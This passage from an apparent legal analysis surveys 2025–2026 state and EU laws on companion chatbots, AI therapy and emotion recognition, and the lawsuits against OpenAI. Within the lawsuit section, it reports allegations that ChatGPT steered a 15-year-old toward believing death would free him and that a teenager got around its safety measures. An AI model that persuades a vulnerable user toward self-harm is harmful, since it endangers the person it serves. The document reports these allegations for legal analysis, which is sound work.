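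The coverage of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), in force since November 2025, depends more on how a system is designed and marketed. The law covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could plausibly argue that ChatGPT is a tool, even though some people befriend it.

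Whether an assistant meets New York's definition may depend largely on the unprompted questions it asks. Suppose a user asks how to make sure their sister gets all their passwords, and the assistant explains and then asks whether the user is all right. Asking is good practice, but it is also an emotional question the user didn't invite, so an assistant that takes this care might come closer to the definition than one that doesn't.

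In both states, the operator must have a protocol for suicidal users before it lets the chatbot talk to anyone. This duty applies to the whole product, so the protocol covers a coding session as well as the nightly chat, and the operator doesn't need to infer which is happening. California's protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such expressions, followed by a similar referral.

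Neither law sets an acceptable error rate or requires notes that carry over between chats, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. Both concern what the user expresses, so a system that detects "I'm going to kill myself tonight" but ignores the question about passwords may well comply. The user must see the referral, so silently moving the message to a more careful model is not enough unless that model provides one.

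California operators must also publish details of their protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The count won't show how many of those referrals were justified. Of a million referrals, about 40,000 would be justified at a precision of 4%, and 820,000 at 82%. The state could learn much more by also asking for the precision.

In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a violation that lasts a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, so private lawsuits may be the stronger deterrent.

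### The laws of 2026 and federal override

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. A bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

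Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot resembles California's, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains, so it probably covers general-purpose assistants too. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds that Oregon requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a crisis referral, and lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. Nebraska's and Idaho's laws, which take effect in July 2027, regulate "conversational AI" rather than companions, so developers will find it harder to argue that these laws exclude ChatGPT.

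The White House wants a single national policy on AI, but its framework is a recommendation and cannot override state laws. As of early April 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding them, and the Justice Department's task force for challenging state AI laws had not yet sued any state, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). A developer that ignored state laws in the hope of a federal override would take a considerable risk.

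### The duty to disclose

The disclosure rules mostly concern whether users know they are talking to AI.

| Law | Who must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human | No set time |
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | A disclosure, then a reminder at least every three hours |
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, then at least every three hours |
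| Georgia, SB 540 | Minors | Hourly reminders |
| EU AI Act | Anyone to whom it isn't obvious | By the first interaction |

In California, the reminder must also suggest a break, and operators must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Oregon and Washington add protections for minors too.

The timing of notices matters for companionship use, because someone who talks to an assistant for 40 minutes every evening would never reach three hours in one sitting. In California, an adult who knows ChatGPT is AI may get no notice. If New York's law applies, the same person would see one every evening. The evidence that such reminders help is weak.

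California's special rules for minors apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, but the statute doesn't specify whether a prediction from someone's chats counts as knowledge. If an uncertain prediction doesn't count, developers have little legal reason under this law to make one, and if it does, a developer that predicts age takes on duties that a competitor avoids by not predicting it. OpenAI can avoid the question by giving the reminders to everyone it places in the teen version of ChatGPT.

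None of these rules requires a developer to tell users that it has inferred loneliness or switched them to another model. California comes closest by requiring companies to publish their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, but these need not explain what happened in a particular chat.

### Limits on AI as a therapist

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids any company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. The word "improve" is very broad, since even a chat that helps someone recover from a divorce might improve their mental health.

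The act probably doesn't apply to an assistant that merely ends up being used as a therapist. It exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy", and its stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy services. But a chatbot that discusses someone's marriage every night does more than a self-help book, and a regulator could argue that its replies aren't "materials". The developer would have the stronger argument only if it didn't present the assistant as a therapist.

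Illinois also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states" in their practice. A therapist who asked an assistant to judge a client's mood from a transcript could break this rule, but it does not cover OpenAI's scanning of ordinary ChatGPT messages for signs of crisis. The act's restriction on AI offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" also applies to licensed professionals, and only in a clinical or professional setting.

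The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) regulates how developers build and describe their systems. It bars AI "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. Providers also may not claim or imply that a system can provide such care, or knowingly program the system to claim this. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Self-help products that don't purport to offer professional care are exempt.

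ChatGPT isn't specifically programmed for therapy, so it probably isn't illegal just because people use it that way. A developer would face more legal risk if it detected therapy-like use and switched users to a model trained in a therapist's techniques, or if it let users declare that use by choosing a mode called "therapist". If someone asks an assistant to be their therapist for the evening, the safest answer is for the assistant to say that it can talk the problem through but isn't a therapist.

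Utah regulates such products instead of banning them. *Mental health chatbots* (Utah Legislature, 2025) defines them partly by whether the supplier represents, or "a reasonable person would believe", that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. To meet the definition, a chatbot's conversations must also resemble confidential talks with a therapist. A general-purpose assistant could meet it by behaving enough like a therapist, even if its marketing didn't change. Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and those that document and follow a suitable safety policy have a defence against some claims.

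A separate Utah law requires disclosure when AI provides regulated services, including mental health advice. Mondaq's *New Utah AI Laws Change Disclosure Requirements and Identity Protections* notes that a company is safe from enforcement if the AI itself clearly discloses at the start and throughout that it isn't human. Tennessee's new law is narrower and prohibits AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional.

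### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition at work and in education, and requires organisations using it elsewhere to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This data comes from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing.

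The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude inference from the content of written text from the definition of emotion recognition, because the words of a message are not biometric data. They include inference from how someone types. A classifier that labels "I can't do this any more" as "suicide risk" is therefore not emotion recognition under the Act. A system intended to reach the same conclusion from a trembling voice would be, because the definition covers intentions as well as emotions. The boundary is awkward for voice chat, where a classifier that processes a transcript might fall outside the rules while one that processes the recording falls inside them.

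New York includes text in its definition of emotional recognition, but uses the term only to help define an AI companion. In Europe, inferring emotion from text may fall outside the AI Act, but the inference may still count as health data under the GDPR.

### What the lawsuits say detection requires

Courts may impose duties beyond these statutes. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its monitoring had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also argued that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

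In the parents' view, a company that can recognise and stop such a conversation must do so. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. The companion laws mainly require a referral after detection, so the case raises the question of whether a developer can repeatedly comply with them and still be negligent. In California, SB 243 expressly leaves other legal duties in place, so complying with it does not bar a negligence claim.

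American law doesn't usually require one person to rescue another, although therapists have special duties because of their relationship with a client. The Raines avoid relying entirely on such a relationship by treating ChatGPT as a defective product. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and negligence. In this kind of argument, the flags help to show that OpenAI knew of the danger and could have built something safer.

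In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). More cases have followed. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The suit alleges that ChatGPT steered his chats towards philosophy without being asked, and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would free him. A suicide classifier might detect little in such a conversation, so the family's case also depends on what ChatGPT contributed to it.

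KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have ruled that detecting a suicidal user creates a duty to intervene. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself.

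Some plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have protected other people. In the stalking case, a judge ordered the company in April to keep the man's account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence would be harder to make if a classifier had flagged him.

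Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On this theory, a developer can be liable for advertising a safeguard it doesn't deliver, even if no law required it.

### Where the duties conflict

Detection can create evidence against the developer. One that flags a suicidal user and does too little may look worse in court than one that never checked. The companion laws largely remove the incentive not to check for suicidal users by making detection compulsory. But California's and New York's don't require developers to look for psychosis, mania or emotional dependence, so a cautious lawyer might advise against looking for them.

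Fear of being sued for doing too little also encourages companies to alert relatives or the police, while privacy law and users' expectations discourage it. The therapy laws add another difficulty, because an assistant that listens well and follows up on a person's depression may serve them better than one that recites a phone number, but it also looks more like a therapist to the "reasonable person" in Utah's definition.

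A developer can satisfy most of these rules with one set of practices for everyone. It should check every conversation for expressions of suicidal thoughts, show a crisis referral when it finds them, and publish how this works. It should tell users daily, and every three hours in long sessions, that they are talking to AI. Minors should get hourly reminders and suggested breaks. The developer must not build or advertise the assistant as a therapist, or let it claim to be one. It also needs to report how many referrals it makes without identifying anyone, and to keep any promise it makes about alerts.

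These statutes do not require the developer to infer that someone is using the assistant for company or as a therapist. If the developer does infer this, it may generally change the assistant's tone or model under these statutes without telling the user, as long as the required notices and crisis referrals still appear.
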